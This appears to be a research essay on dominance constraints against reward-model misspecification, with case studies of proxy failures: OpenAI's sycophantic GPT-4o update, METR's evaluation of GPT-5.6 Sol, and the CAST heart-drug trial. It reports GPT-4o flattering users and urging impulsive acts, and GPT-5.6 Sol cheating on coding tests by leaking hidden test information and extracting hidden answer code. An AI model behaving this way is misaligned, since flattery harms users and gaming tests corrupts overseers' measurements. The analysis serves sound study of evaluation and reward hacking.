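| Maximize a weighted sum of true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play preference optimization | 1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Dominance for both users | 0.62 | 0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

The gains are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. Only the dominance method improved outcomes for both users, though its gain on an equal mixture of the two rewards was 1.09, compared with 1.77 for self-play. The rankings came from the true rewards, so the test shows that training can achieve near-dominance on V when the proxy orders outputs correctly. The test did not cover incorrect rankings, which are the usual problem with a learned reward model.

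### The missing comparison

RAD uses a learned cost model and an independent judge but reports no quantiles of the judge's scores. The Point Bot experiment reports true quantiles, but its reward is not misspecified. Still missing is the direct test outlined earlier, which would train a dominance-constrained policy and a mean-constrained policy on the same proxy and compare them at every quantile of a gold reward. It should also report G⁻ on the proxy, to confirm that the dominance-constrained policy satisfied its constraint.

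The experiment needs separate reward and cost models. With a single reward, exact KL-penalized training already produces a policy that dominates the reference policy, as Gans proved for tilting, so a dominance constraint would change nothing. With separate models, a limit on mean cost leads to tilting by the reward minus λ times the cost. The tilted policy dominates on that combined score but may not dominate on cost. Here is an example with λ and β both equal to 1:

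| | Reward | Cost | Reference policy | Mean-constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0 | 1 | 89% | 52.3% |
| Good answer | 1 | 0 | 10% | 43.4% |
| Useful but harmful answer | 11 | 10 | 1% | 4.3% |

The average cost falls from 0.99 to 0.96, but the harmful answer becomes more than four times as common. A dominance constraint would rule this policy out. The experiment would then show whether the replacement policy is actually safer or only scores better on the cost model.

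No one appears to have published this comparison as of October 2026. A later paper from the RAD group, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), returns to limits on average cost. It leaves the language model unchanged and chooses λ on a small set of prompts. The average cost of the ideal tilted policy never rises as λ grows, so a binary search finds the right value. The paper then uses the combined score in best-of-N and similar methods, which gives no dominance guarantee on cost.

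Other recent work replaces the mean with a different risk measure. Liu, Wu and colleagues maximize CVaR separately on each prompt, which avoids the problems of pooling. Their CVaR covers the reward minus the KL penalty, so a response can fall in the tail either because its reward is low or because the policy makes it much more likely than the reference policy does. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token. Neither method requires dominance over the reference policy.

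The closest thing to a constraint on G⁻ comes from supervised fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start with a model that already answers harmful requests safely and fine-tune it on a task whose training data are half harmful. They measure how much the log-probability of each answer in a set of known safe answers has fallen, and the constraint aims to keep that fall below 0.1 nats for at least 95% of the answers.

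A ramp replaces the count of violations to make the constraint differentiable. With the settings in the main experiments, the ramp limits the average amount by which an answer's loss worsens to 0.005 nats, counting improvements as zero. Pairing the old and new losses in sorted order never gives a larger average worsening than pairing them by answer. The total gap at quantiles where the new losses are worse is therefore also at most 0.005 nats, which is close to dominance.

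They score harm with a separate moderation model at quantiles from the 10th to the 99th, much as the missing experiment would. They report that the method outperformed seven other defences across three models and three tasks. But the constraint applies to the likelihood of fixed safe answers, and no policy searches for responses that a learned reward overrates. The result is therefore good evidence for controlling bad changes directly, but little evidence about reward misspecification.

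Two further papers each supply part of the design. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) compares four families of constraints on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, and finds that policies can meet a limit on average cost while their worst 10% of episodes far exceed it. Whether a method controlled that tail without losing reward depended on the kind of task. Because the simulator supplies the cost, the results show the constraint's effect without a reward model's errors. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots the upper quantiles of risk for language-model agents on multi-step tasks, and reports much lower tails than its baselines with four underlying models. The same risk scorer produced all the curves, so they cannot show harm that the scorer misses.

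## Field cases where the measured score rose and the outcome did not

Proxy scores have also failed in a chatbot release, a capability evaluation and a drug trial, none of which was set up to study such failures. None of the published accounts mentions a dominance test, so these cases are evidence about proxies in use, not about dominance certificates. It is unclear whether any deployed system has had a formal dominance certificate, because developers do not have to publish the tests they run.

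### A chatbot update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

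OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI did not give the weights, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a candid answer scores 3 on the primary signal and 1 on the feedback signal, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 3. If the feedback signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer has the higher combined reward, 3.2 to 2.6. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer has the higher reward, 5 to 4, and training moves probability to it from the candid answer. The new policy then dominates the old one on the combined reward, although the old policy dominates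 on the primary signal alone.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those that tested behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training signal and the test will overrate an agreeable model.

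Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch warned that the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's explanation suggests a failure of C1, the condition that higher scores go with better true outcomes. If users gave higher ratings to agreeable responses that served them worse, the reward rose as the true outcome fell. But C3, which requires responses with the same score to be no worse under the new policy, could also have failed. Users may have given the old model a thumbs-up for useful answers and the new one for pleasant answers. Distinguishing the two failures would require judging responses from both versions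 at each level of the reward, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Months of reassuring answers could do harm even if a single one may not. A reward for single responses cannot measure such harm, and C1 and C3 would have to hold for whole histories of use.

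OpenAI then changed its release process. It added sycophancy evaluations and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Like fresh labels, these steps add evidence about the true outcome. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch.

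### An evaluation that depends on how cheating counts

People broadly agreed afterwards that the outcome in the GPT-4o case was bad. Evaluators could not settle on a score for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

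GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model included code in some intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

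METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in all three. One reason is that a time horizon can be very sensitive to the success rate. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the task length doubles, and it cheats in 20% of runs at every length. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures adds 20 points, so the length at which the model succeeds half the time doubles four times, a 16-fold increase. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no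 data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this size, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

The choice can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each of them attempts the same set of tasks 100 times:

| | Honest solutions | Passes by cheating | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating counts as success | Success rate, cheating runs discarded | Success rate, cheating counts as failure |
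|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Each run scores 1 or 0, so Y dominates if cheating counts as success, X dominates if it counts as failure, and the two tie if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

If the true outcome is an honest solution, this example violates C3. A passing run is still more likely than a failing run to contain an honest solution, so C1 holds. But all of X's passing runs are honest, compared with two thirds of Y's. The same probably happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, given its high rate of detected cheating. Confirming this would require the share of passing runs that involved cheating for both this model and the one it is compared with, which METR's post does not include.

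The true outcome is also open to dispute here. A cheating run is a failure for a company that wants working software, but METR wanted to know what the model is capable of, and a cheating run leaves open whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, since those runs count as successes in all three estimates. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

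METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had a right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR also warns that if later models show far fewer signs of misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, and training that lowers it could make the remaining cheating harder to find.

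### Heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial measured the true outcome, survival, and assigned treatment at random. Heart attack survivors often have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Earlier studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Drugs could suppress the beats, but nobody had established that this saved lives.

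Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on the market. The US regulator had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for some less severe ones that caused symptoms, and doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra heartbeats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them when the trial's results came out (cited in Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

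*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, by the US health institute NHLBI, describes the design of a trial that the institute sponsored. The investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only patients who tolerated a drug, and whose extra beats fell by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

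This entry rule comes close to certifying stochastic dominance, because if every patient's count falls by at least 80%, so does every quantile of the count. The comparison is with the same patients before treatment, and a count can fall partly by chance between recordings. But the drugs had clearly improved the score across the whole distribution before the main trial began.

The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had started the first phase by the end of March 1989. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, who then entered the main trial. After an average of 10 months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

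| | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular rhythm and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

This amounts to about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died in the final analysis, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

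The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems, who might have benefited more. NHLBI stopped that trial early too, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests on the drug.

A smaller study would probably have missed the harm. An earlier pilot study, funded by NHLBI, compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, about 100 per group. In groups of that size, death rates of 3% and 8% would mean about 3 deaths and 8 deaths, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

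In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, DeMets requires a surrogate to predict the clinical outcome, which is roughly C1, and to capture all the effects of the treatment on that outcome, which implies C3. The drugs improved the surrogate and worsened survival, so the surrogate must have failed at least one requirement.

The evidence points to C3. In *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991) found that patients who had more extra beats at the start of the trial were more likely to die if they were on the drugs, but not if they were on placebo. C1 allows the flat relation seen on placebo. If the relation really was flat without treatment, fewer beats would have made no difference to survival, and the extra deaths must have come from some other effect of the drugs. Patients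 on a drug would then have died more often than untreated patients with equally few beats.

This inference has two weaknesses. The placebo group had only 26 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests, too few to rule out a moderate relation. Denes and colleagues also used counts from before treatment. A direct test of C3 would compare patients with the same count during treatment. Maloney wrote at the time that the trial data did not clearly establish why the drugs caused more deaths.

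Other measurements of heart rhythm, such as the rate of new nonfatal episodes, might not have revealed the danger either. Wyse, Morganroth and colleagues (1994) studied the first phase, when doctors were still adjusting the drugs. New episodes of sustained but nonfatal rapid rhythm were about as common on the drugs (0.4%) as on placebo (0.5%), but deaths from irregular rhythm were three times as common (1.6% against 0.5%).

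### How often proxies fail, and whether a quantile test would help

Cases like these become public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often proxies fail. Some proxies hold up, as blood glucose did in the approval of Jardiance. Even a single product provides too few cases to estimate the failure rate well. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025. If the April update was one of them, the observed failure rate is one in five, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had problems that nobody noticed.

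A quantile test could have found little new in these cases. Thumbs-up ratings and pass/fail results on coding tasks take only two values, so the test would have added nothing to the averages that OpenAI and METR already had. In the heart trial, the entry rule had already ensured a large improvement at every quantile of the extra-beat count.

The remaining possibility is a separate dominance test on OpenAI's primary reward signal. If the April update scored worse on that signal than the previous version, the test could have failed and given OpenAI a numerical warning to set beside the testers' impressions. Comparing average scores on the signal might have given the same warning. OpenAI has not published either version's scores, so outsiders cannot check whether the update scored worse.
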